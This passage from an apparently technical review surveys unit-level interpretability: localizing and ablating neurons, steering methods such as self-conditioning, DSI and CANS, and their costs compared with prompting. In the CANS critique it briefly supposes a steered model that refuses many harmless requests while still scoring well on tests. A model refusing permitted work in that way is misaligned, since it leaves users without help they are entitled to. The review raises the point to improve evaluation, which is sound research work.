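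Two models account for most of that difference. Gemma-3-4B lost 20.91 points and Mistral-7B lost 12.72, while the other five lost an average of 3.9 and DeepSeek-7B lost only 0.76. Phenomena with more consistent units didn't show larger drops. So a localizer can find nearly the same units from new sentences, and removing them may still have little effect. One possible reason is that other units compensate for the removed ones, but the paper doesn't test this.

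The main finding is that different types of agreement share more units with each other than with other grammar. The three types are agreement between subject and verb ("the keys are"), between determiner and noun ("these keys"), and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the person it refers to. Units for one type overlapped by 15% to 23% on average with units for the other two, and by 6% to 8% with units for grammar that doesn't involve agreement. Russian agreement units overlapped with the English ones by 10%, and Chinese agreement units by 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement (a rank correlation of 0.46).

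The researchers also swapped nouns or verbs for others of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but leaves the grammar correct. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. The lowest overlap between types of agreement was only slightly higher, at 15%, so some of the shared units may respond to changed words in general. Overlap also doesn't prove that units share a function. Testing that would mean removing the units for subject-verb agreement and checking whether the model gets worse at agreement in phrases like "these keys" but not at unrelated grammar.

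### Why the studies disagree

Jamaa and colleagues found no special role for units that Han and colleagues would lead one to expect. The two studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison explains the conflict, but the other results help to narrow it down:

| Difference | Jamaa and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Could it explain the conflict alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3–90 billion parameters | 24–123 billion | Unlikely: four models appear in both |
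| Replacement value | Zero | Value on another input | No, but it changes the size of the effect |
| Share removed | 1% | 0.1% | Probably not |
| Kind of unit | Layer outputs | MLP neurons | Not tested for reasoning |
| Selection | By response | By estimated effect | Not tested separately |
| Stimuli | 10 stories or 100 sums per condition | Usually about 1,000 minimal pairs per task | Not tested separately |

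Han and colleagues found the modular pattern in all four shared models (Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B), so these models were large enough to have it. Their controls on Qwen2.5-32B show that the pattern still appears when neurons are zeroed. However, zeroing the neurons for one social task lowered performance on the others by only 1.5 points, and an effect that small would be easy to miss in a comparison of 11 models.

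Removing more neurons made the effects less specific. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing 0.1% of neurons did nine times as much harm to the neurons' own domain as to others. At 1% the ratio was 4.7, and at 5% it was 2.6. A less selective list of neurons would therefore weaken the result without eliminating it. But removing 1% of the layer outputs isn't equivalent to removing 1% of the MLP neurons, because a layer output carries the contributions of many earlier blocks.

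The grammar study is evidence that layer outputs selected by response can affect a model's answers, at least when the stimuli are minimal pairs and the test requires the same judgement. This makes it more likely that the stimuli were a problem for the theory-of-mind and arithmetic localizers. The theory-of-mind localizer had only twenty stories, and the arithmetic localizer compared large numbers with small ones, but its units were tested on algebra and geometry. Selecting units by response is probably also a problem, because it can't exclude units like the second neuron in the attribution example, which detect the contrast but have no effect on the answer.

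Han and colleagues changed both the stimuli and the selection method, and none of their controls separates the effects of the two. A direct test could use their minimal pairs in Qwen2.5-32B to choose the same number of MLP neurons twice, once by t statistic and once by attribution patching, then zero each set and compare both with 100 random sets. If zeroing the neurons chosen by t statistic did almost as much specific harm as zeroing those chosen by attribution patching, better stimuli would explain most of the disagreement. The reverse test, attribution patching on the old localizers, is harder because someone would first have to rewrite the stimuli, such as hard and easy sums or stories about beliefs and photographs, as pairs of equal length that differ only in the detail that changes the answer.

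## Steering by setting selected neurons

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a unit. Researchers can also hold a unit at the value it would have if a concept were present and see whether the model then generates text about that concept. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, call this self-conditioning because the units that steer the model are its own detectors for the concept.

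### Self-conditioning

To steer towards a concept $c$, they rank all units by how well each one detects it (average precision, or AP), take the top $k$, and fix every one of them at its average response to sentences that contain the concept:

$$do(c,k):\quad h_m\leftarrow \mathbb{E}\,[\,h_m\mid c\text{ present}\,]\quad\text{for each of the top }k\text{ units }m.$$

As in their 2020 study, the units are output coordinates of linear layers, but that study used the median instead of the average. They score a sentence by the unit's highest activation in it, so the operation holds each unit at a typical peak throughout the text. If a bird unit has activations of 0, 0, 8 and 0 in a normal sentence, self-conditioning sets it to 8 at all four tokens, quadrupling its total activation. This may be one reason the method produces repetitive text at high doses.

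Suau and colleagues explain the method with a formula for the probability of a text $x$ given the concept:

$$p(x\mid c)\propto p(c\mid x)\,p(x).$$

The factor $p(x)$ is high for plausible text, and $p(c\mid x)$ is high for text that contains the concept. They suggest that the expert units supply $p(c\mid x)$, so that raising $k$ gives the concept more weight until it outweighs plausibility. The formula describes this trade-off well, but it isn't evidence about the units, because any method that pushes a model hard towards a concept would have it too.

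In the 2020 study by Suau and colleagues, setting 50 units in GPT-2 Large, or 0.012% of its 414,720, was enough to change the topic to football. The prompt was the opening of the paper's own abstract, about transformer models ("TMs"). The continuation had a coach in it and said that some TMs specialise in "the shooting skills of throwing and catching". Another example shows what happened as they raised the dose for "bird" after the words "Once upon a time":

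| Units set | What GPT-2 Large wrote about |
|---|---|
| 0 | A friend who taught English |
| 40 | Treasures and a horse |
| 60 | An invasion of house sparrows |
| 80 | Ancestors who rode on "chicken-like air wings" |
| 200 | The word "bird", over and over |

The text began to mention birds somewhere between 40 and 60 set units, and it had collapsed by 200. Even at 60 units, the sentence about sparrows was ungrammatical. Success also seemed to depend on how well the best unit detected the concept. For "smoke", whose best unit had an AP of 0.9999, setting 60 units gave a readable passage that mentioned smoke. For "work", whose best unit had an AP of 0.85, none of the numbers of units tried in the examples gave readable text about work. These are single continuations, so they only illustrate the pattern.

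### Gender bias in GPT-2

Suau and colleagues tested the method on gender bias in GPT-2 Medium, using 1,037 prompts such as "The nurse said that". For each prompt, they increased the number of units set for "woman" or "man" until the model was equally likely to continue with female and male pronouns. The median number of units required was about 15 for "woman" (0.007% of the total) and 4 for "man". Prompts for which the model was more biased required more units (correlations of 0.81 and 0.65).

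They compared the fluency of the text at this point with that of two other methods. FUDGE changes the probabilities of the next token with a separately trained classifier, and PPLM-BoW adjusts the model's activations to make words on a list more likely. Lower perplexity means more fluent text:

| Method | Median perplexity, steering towards "woman" | Towards "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioning | 69.5 | 64.6 |
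| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM-BoW | 288.2 | 262.5 |

FUDGE and PPLM-BoW used a single word to describe the concept, while self-conditioning used at least 100 sentences. Suau and colleagues acknowledge that longer word lists might have helped FUDGE and PPLM-BoW.

Text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns can also still be biased. Given the prompt "The warrior desired that", one steered continuation was about a woman who wished to "be able to bear children". The units for "woman" probably carry associations with women as well as the pronoun, so correcting one bias can introduce another.

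To check the ranking, Suau and colleagues compared the top 30 units with lower-ranked groups of 30 and with ten random sets. The top 30 raised the probability of the intended pronoun most, though they tried only one prompt for each gender. Some lower groups, such as units 121 to 150 for "man", raised it more than the groups ranked just above them, so AP predicts a unit's effect imperfectly. Setting expert units to zero did not remove a concept, as one would expect if other units carry the same information.

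### The Big Five study

Harada and Hamada used the same ranking to select neurons for personality traits. They tested how setting these neurons affected both a probe's readings of the model's internal activity and the model's answers, so the two effects can be compared.

They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the 60 classification prompts described earlier. They ranked every MLP neuron by how well its value just before the nonlinear function separated a trait's 12 statements from the other 48. The 1,000 most selective neurons for each trait were concentrated in layers 6–11 and 16–19 of the model's 32.

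The lists for different traits had far fewer neurons in common than random lists would. Harada and Hamada conclude that the traits have largely separate neurons, but the ranking makes a small overlap more likely. If all the extraversion statements rank first for a neuron, the agreeableness statements must rank lower, so the neuron is less likely to score well on both traits.

To change the model's reading of a statement from one trait to another, the researchers boosted the neurons for the new trait and suppressed those for the original trait at the same time. They set the new trait's neurons to the 99th percentile of their values on that trait's 12 statements, and the original trait's neurons to the 1st percentile of their values on the other traits' 48 statements. With so few statements, these percentiles are practically the highest and lowest values that occurred.

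The intervention changed far more neurons than self-conditioning does. It changed the top 30% for each trait, about 4,300 neurons in one layer or 138,000 in the whole model.

| | Probe | Generated label |
|---|---|---|
| Where they changed neurons | Layer 16 | All layers |
| Highest success rate for a trait | Over 80% | Roughly 50% |
| Changes to a third trait | Few | Often as common as successes |

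Boosting the new trait's neurons alone moved the probe's prediction to that trait, with little spillover to other traits. Suppressing the old trait's neurons mostly moved the prediction to a third trait. It moved to the new trait only about a quarter as often as it spilled over, roughly as expected if the new prediction were random.

The generated labels were harder to control. The intervention worked best for extraversion. When Harada and Hamada tried to produce "Agreeableness" or "Negative Emotionality", the model often answered "Extraversion" instead, and the effects for conscientiousness and open-mindedness were small. Changing only layer 16, where the intervention had reliably changed the probe's output, had almost no effect on the labels.

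The arithmetic of the network makes this gap less surprising. An MLP and a linear probe both compute weighted sums. If the probe reads the stream just after the changed block, setting each neuron $u$ from $n_u$ to $c_u$ changes the probe's score for a trait by about

$$\sum_u (c_u-n_u)\,(w_u^{\text{out}}\cdot p),$$

where $p$ contains the probe's weights for that trait. Thousands of small contributions add up, and nothing can compensate for them. The generated label also depends on the 16 layers that follow, and these can weaken or override the change.

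Harada and Hamada used the same 60 statements to select the neurons, choose their new values and test the effect, so the success rates would probably be lower on new statements. They report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. That comparison matters a lot at a dose of 30%, because setting any 4,300 neurons to the values they have on extraversion statements might move a probe's output towards extraversion.

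The model only had to name a trait, not display it. An intervention that makes "Extraversion" a more likely answer to a classification question may not make the model chattier. Harada and Hamada leave open-ended text for future work.

### When zeroing improves performance

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, studied six emotions and four rhetorical devices, such as sarcasm, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They selected the 1% of MLP neurons whose activity was most concentrated on particular labels. Adding the neurons' typical activations for a target emotion made the model classify more sentences as that emotion. Like Harada and Hamada, they measured how the model classified text, not whether its own writing became happier or more sarcastic.

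When they set the selected neurons to zero, accuracy rose for eight of the ten labels, by as much as 10.7 percentage points for humour. They therefore designed another method, which selects neurons by how much their activations differ between target sentences and other sentences, and weakens them instead of zeroing them. If accuracy on a development set doesn't fall, the method repeats with stricter selection and stronger weakening. With this method, accuracy on the test set fell for all ten labels, by 4.3 to 14.3 points.

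Zheng and colleagues present this as a more reliable way to verify what neurons do, but strengthening the intervention until performance drops would probably work with many sets of neurons. Separate test data can't correct for this, because the damage is real and will also appear on new sentences. A fair control would tune the intervention on random neurons in the same way and check whether performance drops as much.

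### Why good detectors can be poor handles

Self-conditioning relies on texts usually staying on topic. If the units that detect football are active, that is evidence that the text is about football, so more football is a good prediction. Self-conditioning can fail for things that people do once. After an apology, the next sentence is more likely to be "Don't worry about it" than another apology. Activating a unit that detects apologies perfectly could therefore make the model write as if someone had just apologised, which might make it less likely to apologise.

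The units that produce an apology have to be active before the word "sorry", for example when the text has described a bent hinge but nobody has mentioned it yet. Recording activations at "sorry" will mostly find units that respond to the word or to the completed act. To find units that produce apologies, a researcher could record activations at the last token before the apology and compare them with activations at the same point in texts where the speaker doesn't apologise.

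Hase and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap between locating a fact and changing it. They restored activations in runs with a corrupted prompt to see which layers brought back the right answer, but these layers were not reliably the best ones to edit. Both procedures intervene on the model, so the gap isn't just due to relying on correlational evidence. One possible reason is that an edit can work without repairing the original mechanism, as long as it adds enough evidence for the new answer at some point before the output.

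For steering, the obvious response is to select units by how much changing them moves the output in the desired direction.

### Selecting coordinates by their effect

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, do this with the output coordinates of attention heads, which they call neurons. Their method, DSI, starts from two sets of prompts. The positive prompts contain ten solved examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and the negative ones contain only the question. For each coordinate $i$, they calculate

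$$a'_i=\overline{a_i}^{\,+}-\overline{a_i}^{\,-},\qquad e_i=a'_i\;\overline{\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial a_i}},$$

where $a'_i$ is the difference between its average activations on the two sets and $f_y$ is the logit of the correct answer. The product $e_i$ estimates how much the logit would rise if they added $a'_i$ to the coordinate. This is close to attribution patching, except that DSI adds to the activation instead of replacing it. Gradients in deep networks can be erratic, so Ernst and colleagues calculate them with modified rules that make them more stable.

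Each estimate is for changing one coordinate alone. Suppose coordinates A and B each raise the logit by 3, but together they also raise it by only 3 because they feed the same later head. Coordinate C raises it by 2 independently. Picking the two highest estimates selects A and B, which raise the logit by 3, while A and C would raise it by 5. DSI therefore refines the selection by giving every coordinate a multiplier, which starts at 1 for the $n$ highest estimates and 0 for the rest. An optimiser then adjusts the multipliers for up to 50 steps and can swap coordinates in and out, as long as at most $n$ are active.

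Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on 12 tasks. In six of them the answer is in the prompt, as when the model has to pick the fruit from a list of words ("extractive" tasks), and in the other six it isn't ("abstractive" tasks). They compared it with function vectors, which are dense directions built from the average outputs of the heads that contribute most to such tasks. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent on questions without examples:

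| Method | Abstractive: Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 3 (8B) | Gemma 3 (4B) | Extractive: Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 3 (8B) | Gemma 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 | 4 | 1 | 28 | 3 | 12 |
| Function vector, best layer | 57 | 33 | – | 63 | 43 | – |
| 64 coordinates, no refinement | 66 | 53 | 72 | 73 | 65 | 74 |
| 64 coordinates, refined | 89 | 87 | 86 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| 2,560–4,096 coordinates, refined | 90 | 89 | 89 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

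Sixty-four coordinates are less than 0.1% of the total in each model. Using dozens of times as many hardly helped, and some tasks needed only 4 to 32. Accuracy often matched that of prompting with ten solved examples.

The comparison with function vectors is uneven. DSI trains a very small number of parameters, adjusting its multipliers to produce the correct answers on training questions, while a function vector is mostly an average. Using DSI without refinement makes the comparison fairer, and it still does better than the best function vector on average, although it also uses the correct answers to compute gradients. Comparing DSI with a dense vector optimised on the same questions would be a harder test of whether steering a few coordinates is better than steering all of them.

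The tasks are also narrow. Ernst and colleagues checked only the first token of each answer, and the models could usually do the tasks when given examples. The results are good evidence that setting a few coordinates can switch on an ability a model already has, but they don't establish how well the approach would control a long reply.

### How the coordinates interact

To measure interactions, Ernst and colleagues took the 16 coordinates with the highest estimated effects on English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2. They changed some of these one at a time and others in pairs from different layers. Changing some single coordinates lowered the logit of the correct word, although their estimated effect was to raise it. Some pairs worked best with different strengths for the two coordinates, so a common multiplier would not have been ideal for them.

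Spreading the changes over several layers helped most when only a few coordinates were changed. With 64 or more coordinates, changing a single layer a third of the way through the model worked about as well.

In a test on open-ended text, Ernst and colleagues found a set of 256 coordinates for steering Gemma-2-9B towards each of 150 concepts, including grammatical and scientific ones. Sets for related concepts overlapped more, which suggests that part of each set is specific to its concept. But 81 coordinates appeared in over 80% of the sets, so this shared group made up at least a quarter of the average set. These shared coordinates may do something general, such as making the model more responsive to any steering, which is a reason to be careful about calling the selected coordinates concept units.

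### How much a single neuron can take

Changing a neuron's activation too little has no effect, and changing it too much makes the text incoherent. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) tries to predict these limits for a single MLP neuron. The steered behaviours include switching from English to Chinese and multiplying when the prompt asks for a sum.

Liu adds $t$ times the neuron's output weights $v$ to the residual stream $r$, so $t$ is the dose. Because later blocks rescale the stream, what matters is how far it has turned towards $v$. Since $v$ is usually almost perpendicular to $r$ at the start, this depends only on the dose relative to a budget $B$:

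$$B=\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert},\qquad g=\frac{t}{B},\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}.$$

At $t=B$, the neuron's contribution is as long as the stream, and their sum lies at 45° to each. Liu measured this curve in six kinds of model, and the measurements matched the formula to two decimal places.

The behaviour changes once $\cos\theta$ passes a trigger, and the text collapses once it passes a ceiling. For changes of language or arithmetic operator, the trigger is about 0.3. In Qwen and Llama models, collapse comes at about 1.4 to 1.7 times $B$. If the stream has length 100 and $v$ has length 2, then $B=50$. With a collapse at 1.5 times $B$, the doses would work out like this:

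| Dose $t$ | $g$ | $\cos\theta$ | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.20 | No change |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.37 | New behaviour, readable text |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.71 | New behaviour, readable text |
| 80 | 1.6 | 0.85 | Repetition or nonsense |

For another neuron with output weights ten times as long, $B$ would be 5, and a dose of 10 would be destructive. Researchers who use the same fixed dose in two studies could therefore conclude that one neuron controls a behaviour and another only does damage, although both would work at the right dose. In the Gemma models that Liu tested, the text collapses at about 0.31 times $B$, or a $\cos\theta$ of 0.30, which leaves almost no room above the trigger.

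One of Liu's examples is a neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B that makes the model answer English prompts in Chinese. Another, in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, makes the model multiply instead of add. Both behaviours are easy to score without a human judge, but each is a switch between two things the model does all the time. A trigger of 0.3 may be too low for behaviours that don't involve such a switch.

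The theory is less successful at predicting which neurons will work. Liu acknowledges that the rule is close to a definition, since controlling a model coherently means changing its behaviour before its text collapses. The rule's value depends on predicting the limits in advance. On 15 held-out neurons, the predicted verdict was correct for 11, while always giving the more common verdict would have been correct for 10. Text passes Liu's coherence test if it doesn't repeat itself too much, so fluent text on the wrong subject would pass.

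Liu also claims that gradients are a bad way to find controlling neurons. In a comparison with equal computing time, ranking neurons by how much their activations differed between contrasting prompts recovered all four neurons, while ranking them by gradient recovered none. This seems to contradict DSI, which begins with gradients. But four neurons is a very small sample, and Liu originally found most candidates by contrasting activations, which may favour that method.

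The two studies also differ in how much they change each unit. Liu changes one neuron enough to shift the direction of the whole residual stream, well beyond the small changes for which gradients are accurate. DSI spreads the change over many coordinates and rechecks the effects as it goes. Both studies found that a single gradient calculation is unreliable for choosing the final intervention, though it may still be a good starting point when the changes are small.

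### Limiting damage to other abilities

A neuron with a strong effect on apologies may also be important for arithmetic, so *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates both the benefit and the harm of changing each neuron. It multiplies every MLP neuron in the model by its own factor $\alpha_j$ instead of selecting a subset, and most factors stay close to 1.

For the benefit, Wu and colleagues mark words in the model's own responses that express the behaviour, such as "unethical" in a refusal. They then calculate $g_j$, the rate at which the log-probability of these words changes with $\alpha_j$. For behaviours they want to suppress, they reverse the sign. For the cost, they let the model continue ordinary Wikipedia passages and calculate $F_j$, which measures how strongly scaling the neuron would change the probabilities of those continuations. They then look for the changes with the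 largest total benefit whose total cost stays within a budget $\epsilon$. The solution is

$$\alpha_j=1+\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\sum_k g_k^2/(F_k+\lambda)}}\;\frac{g_j}{F_j+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents extreme values. A neuron gets a large change if it has a large benefit for its cost.

Suppose neuron A has a benefit of 2 and a penalty $F+\lambda$ of 4, and neuron B has a benefit of 1 and a penalty of 0.5. With a budget of 0.06, the square root is 0.2, so A gets a factor of 1.1 and B a factor of 1.4. The estimated benefit is $2\times0.1+1\times0.4=0.6$. Scaling both neurons equally within the same budget would give only 0.49. Ranking by gradient alone would put A first, although B is the better choice.

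Each factor is constant, so Wu and colleagues can multiply it into the neuron's output weights once, and the model then runs at its normal speed.

Three of their results show how well this can work. Capability is the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions:

| Model | Unwanted behaviour | Before (%) | After (%) | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
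| Qwen3-4B | Complying with harmful requests | 15.50 | 1.75 | −1.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | Writing toxic text | 19.17 | 1.00 | No loss |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Giving false answers | 17.75 | 0.75 | −0.06 |

H-Neurons, an earlier method that scales a selected group of neurons by a common factor, reduced false answers in the same Llama model slightly further, to 0.25%, but lowered capability by 17.42 points. Wu and colleagues also tested a version of CANS that uses only the gradients and scales a selected group of neurons uniformly. On harmful requests to Llama-3, it achieved similar control but lowered capability by 8.56 points, compared with 3.56 for the full method. Accounting for the loss of capability and giving each neuron its own factor therefore seems to help, although this comparison can't separate their effects.

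CANS reduced false answers in Qwen3-4B only modestly, and beyond some point a larger budget stopped helping. It also ignores interactions between neurons when it calculates the cost. The method requires words that mark the behaviour, as "sorry" often marks an apology, and some behaviours, such as a lack of tact, have no such word.

The comparison is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues report, for each steering method, the dose with the lowest rate of unwanted behaviour, regardless of its effect on capability. If a method works well at a moderate dose but damages the model at the highest one, this rule can select the damaging dose. Capability scores also don't measure every kind of spillover. A model that refuses many harmless requests could still do well on multiple-choice questions, and a low rate of false answers doesn't mean that the remaining answers are informative.

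### Choosing the number of units and the strength

A researcher who wants to make a model apologise has to choose both the number of units $k$ and the strength $s$. One way to define the strength is as the share of the distance from a unit's current activation to its typical value $\bar h_c$ for the concept:

$$h\leftarrow h+s\,(\bar h_c-h).$$

With $s=1$, this is self-conditioning. A smaller $s$ leaves some of the unit's normal response intact, and a larger one pushes it beyond its typical value. The choice could then proceed in these steps:

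1. Divide the prompts into three sets, with all prompts about the same incident in the same set. Use the first set to rank the units, the second to compare doses and the third for a final test.
2. Before running anything, write down the limits on spillover. For example, the model may apologise in at most 5% of situations where no apology is due, and at most 1% of replies may be incoherent.
3. Try a grid of doses on the second set, such as $k=1,2,4,8,\dots$ with several strengths for each. Generate full replies, because a dose that changes the first word correctly may ruin the rest.
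4. Repeat every dose with random units, matched for layer and for the size of the total change.
5. Among the doses that stay within the limits and do clearly better than random units, choose the one with the highest success rate. If several are about equally good, take the smallest.
6. Run that dose once on the third set.

The results on the second set might look like this (invented numbers, in per cent):

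| $k$ | $s$ | Apologises when it should | Apologises when it shouldn't | Incoherent replies | Random units: apologises when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 | 3 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 52 | 4 | 0 | 41 |
| 32 | 1 | 74 | 5 | 1 | 42 |
| 32 | 2 | 88 | 21 | 3 | 47 |
| 128 | 1 | 90 | 34 | 6 | 55 |

The rule gives 32 units at a strength of 1. Choosing by success alone would have given 128 units, and the model would then have apologised in a third of the situations where it shouldn't.

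The third set is necessary because the best score among many doses is usually partly luck, as it is among many neurons. Suppose 30 doses each have a true success rate of 50%, and the researcher tests each on a separate set of 20 prompts. The highest score will be about 73% on average. Using the same prompts for every dose reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

The number of prompts matters for the final test too. A measured success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 200 prompts, and about 35 points with five. When Ernst and colleagues steered open-ended text, they calibrated the strength for each concept on five instructions and tested it on five others. Five test instructions per concept are reasonable for comparing methods over 500 concepts, but far too few to establish that steering works for any particular concept. If the apology units succeed on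 74% of the second set and 69% of the third, the researcher should report 69%.

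## What unit-level steering costs and how it compares with prompting and other methods

Even if steering 32 apology units succeeds on 69% of new prompts, adding a line such as "Apologise if you have caused someone harm" to the prompt might work as well with far less effort. Steering requires labelled texts, computation to find the units, trials to set the strength, and extra computation for each generated token, though papers often call it lightweight. It also makes the model lose some abilities and requires access to the model's activations, which customers of closed models don't have.

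### Counting the costs

Many of the figures come from three comparisons. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on hundreds of concepts. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) tested how well several interpretability methods steer towards simple topics. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) re-examined sparse autoencoder features. The CANS paper by Wu, Xie and colleagues adds figures for fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices alongside the frozen weights, and for AurA (Suau and colleagues, 2024), which weakens each unit according to how well it detects unwanted text. The figures for optimised sparse coordinates come from DSI, the method of Ernst and colleagues.

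| Method | Labelled texts | Finding or training | Setting the strength | Extra work per generated token | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | None | Rewording | Attention to the added prompt | Text only |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 108–500 responses | Up to 30 passes through the data, with gradients | Choosing when to stop | None once merged into the weights | Weights, or a provider's training service |
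| Contrast direction | 144 | One forward pass per text | Trials on 5 instructions | One vector addition | Activations |
| Expert units (AurA) | 1,280 responses for refusals | One forward pass per text | None, a formula sets it | One multiplication per unit | Activations |
| Optimised sparse coordinates (DSI) | 144–200 | Roughly 4,000–50,000 forward and backward passes | Trials on 5 instructions | One addition per coordinate | Activations and gradients |
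| Sparse autoencoder feature | At least 50 with the label, in a larger collection | Training the autoencoder, then labelling its features | 20 strengths, 20 replies each | Two vector operations | Activations and an autoencoder for that layer |

Labelled texts can be very cheap. In AxBench, a language model writes each example for less than $0.00006, so 144 examples cost less than one cent. Generating texts this way does not protect against confounds, though, and a person would need much longer to design the matched controls for the apology prompts.

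The running cost of an autoencoder feature is also lower than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen set feature $f$ from its current value $z_f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, turn all the features back into an activation vector, and add the part of the original vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, which leaves

$$x\leftarrow x+(\alpha-z_f)\,w_f,$$

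where $w_f$ is the feature's direction. This has the same form as setting an MLP neuron. It takes one inner product to calculate $z_f$ and one vector addition. Training the autoencoder is expensive, but other researchers have already done this for some open models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

### When the savings exceed the search

Suppose a company can push a model towards apologising either by steering it or by adding a 60-token instruction to every call. We measure the work in token passes, where one token pass is the work of running one token forward through the model. The backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, so the two together take about three token passes per token. We assume that every text is 50 tokens long.

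Ranking every neuron on 400 sentences takes $400\times50=20{,}000$ token passes, and the same run yields a contrast direction. For AxBench, Ernst and colleagues optimised each set of coordinates on 72 positive examples, with up to 30 steps from each of two starting points. That is about $72\times30\times2=4{,}320$ forward and backward passes, or 648,000 token passes. Their search for the twelve simpler tasks used 100 prompts, up to 50 steps and ten starting points, or about 50,000 forward and backward passes. These figures are rough because the optimiser can stop early but may also need extra passes to choose a step size.

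Steering also requires choosing a strength. Trying 20 strengths on 20 prompts, as Jørgensen and Hansen did, produces 400 replies. If each prompt and reply together have 150 tokens, this adds 60,000 token passes, three times as many as ranking the neurons requires.

| Method | Search | Search plus tuning | Calls before it costs less than the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert units or contrast direction | 20,000 | 80,000 | About 1,300 |
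| Sparse coordinates, shorter search | 648,000 | 708,000 | 11,800 |
| Sparse coordinates, longer search | 7,500,000 | 7,560,000 | 126,000 |

A busy service would recover any of these costs quickly, but a researcher with 500 test prompts would not. However, servers can store and reuse the intermediate results for a fixed prompt, which removes most of steering's saving over prompting. Even 7.5 million token passes through an eight-billion-parameter model should take only minutes on a modern GPU, so people's time is likely to cost more than the computation. Neither method is expensive enough to settle the choice, so the quality of the results matters more.

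### AxBench

AxBench measures how well methods detect a concept in text and steer a model to include it. Wu, Arora and colleagues took the concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2, a family of open models. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the two-billion-parameter model and two in the nine-billion-parameter model. The concepts include ordinary topics, such as "references to candy and confectionery products", and odd mixtures, such as "references to big data technologies and hadron physics".

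To test steering, they gave the model everyday instructions that had nothing to do with the concept. Another language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean:

$$S=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. A reply with ratings of 2, 2 and 2 scores 2, and one with 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If the reply is fluent and full of candy but ignores the instruction, it scores 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the strength on five instructions and tested it on five others.

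Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. The difference of means was much less effective, and sparse autoencoder features did worse still. For detection, however, methods such as the difference of means performed best. A contrast direction may therefore be useful for monitoring a model even if prompting is better for steering it.

The benchmark's training texts may have made the difference of means look worse than it is. GPT-4o-mini generated the texts with the concept, while the Gemma model being steered generated those without it. The difference between the two sets' means therefore includes any difference in style between the models. The texts with the concept were also responses to instructions from that concept's genre (prose, code or maths), while the others were responses to instructions from a mixture of genres. Matched texts from the same model would have been a fairer test.

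AxBench also uses weaker versions of two other methods. Zou and colleagues paired texts that differed in the concept, but AxBench pairs texts at random, so in about half of the pairs both texts have the concept or both lack it. Its version of principal component analysis uses only texts with the concept and first subtracts their average, which removes most of what they have in common. The poor results for these versions are therefore weak evidence of how well either method works with carefully paired texts.

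Wu, Arora and colleagues also trained a single direction on the same data with a method called ReFT-r1, which optimizes the direction both to detect the concept and to make the example replies more probable. ReFT-r1 was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning, so one direction can steer fairly well if the researcher chooses it for its effect on the output. This agrees with the evidence that single units that detect a concept well often have little influence on the output.

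### Improvements since AxBench

DSI performs about as well on this benchmark as recent methods that change the whole residual stream. For this result, Ernst and colleagues changed as many head-output coordinates as the stream has dimensions (2,304 or 3,584). Changing 1,024 coordinates worked about as well, and changing 64 still matched the older steering baselines. Ernst and colleagues also point to newer methods. RePS trains a direction on preferences between replies, and HyperSteer uses a second network to compute a steering vector for the model's current state.

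Ernst and colleagues used sets of 256 coordinates to study the 150 concepts that scored above 0.75, which they treated as success. First-person pronouns scored 1.64, and the mixture of big data and hadron physics scored 0.80. An average of 0.80 over five replies could mean two perfect replies and three complete failures. This is adequate for studying which coordinates affect a concept, but hardly for a product whose replies must include the concept every time.

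Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because many features had the wrong labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and measured how well each feature's activity in a post predicted each tag. They then removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the 50 best matches.

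With these labels and a separate strength for each feature, autoencoder steering came close to AxBench's result for LoRA fine-tuning, though it fell short of prompting. Wrong labels therefore probably explain much of the earlier failure. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested the features that best matched a tag, while AxBench started from a list of concepts. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept, such as apologies, may find that the autoencoder has no usable feature for it.

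They also point out that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This matters when comparing theories of how models represent concepts, but less when choosing a tool, since the training is already in the model and using it takes no extra work.

### Changing the topic without ruining the text

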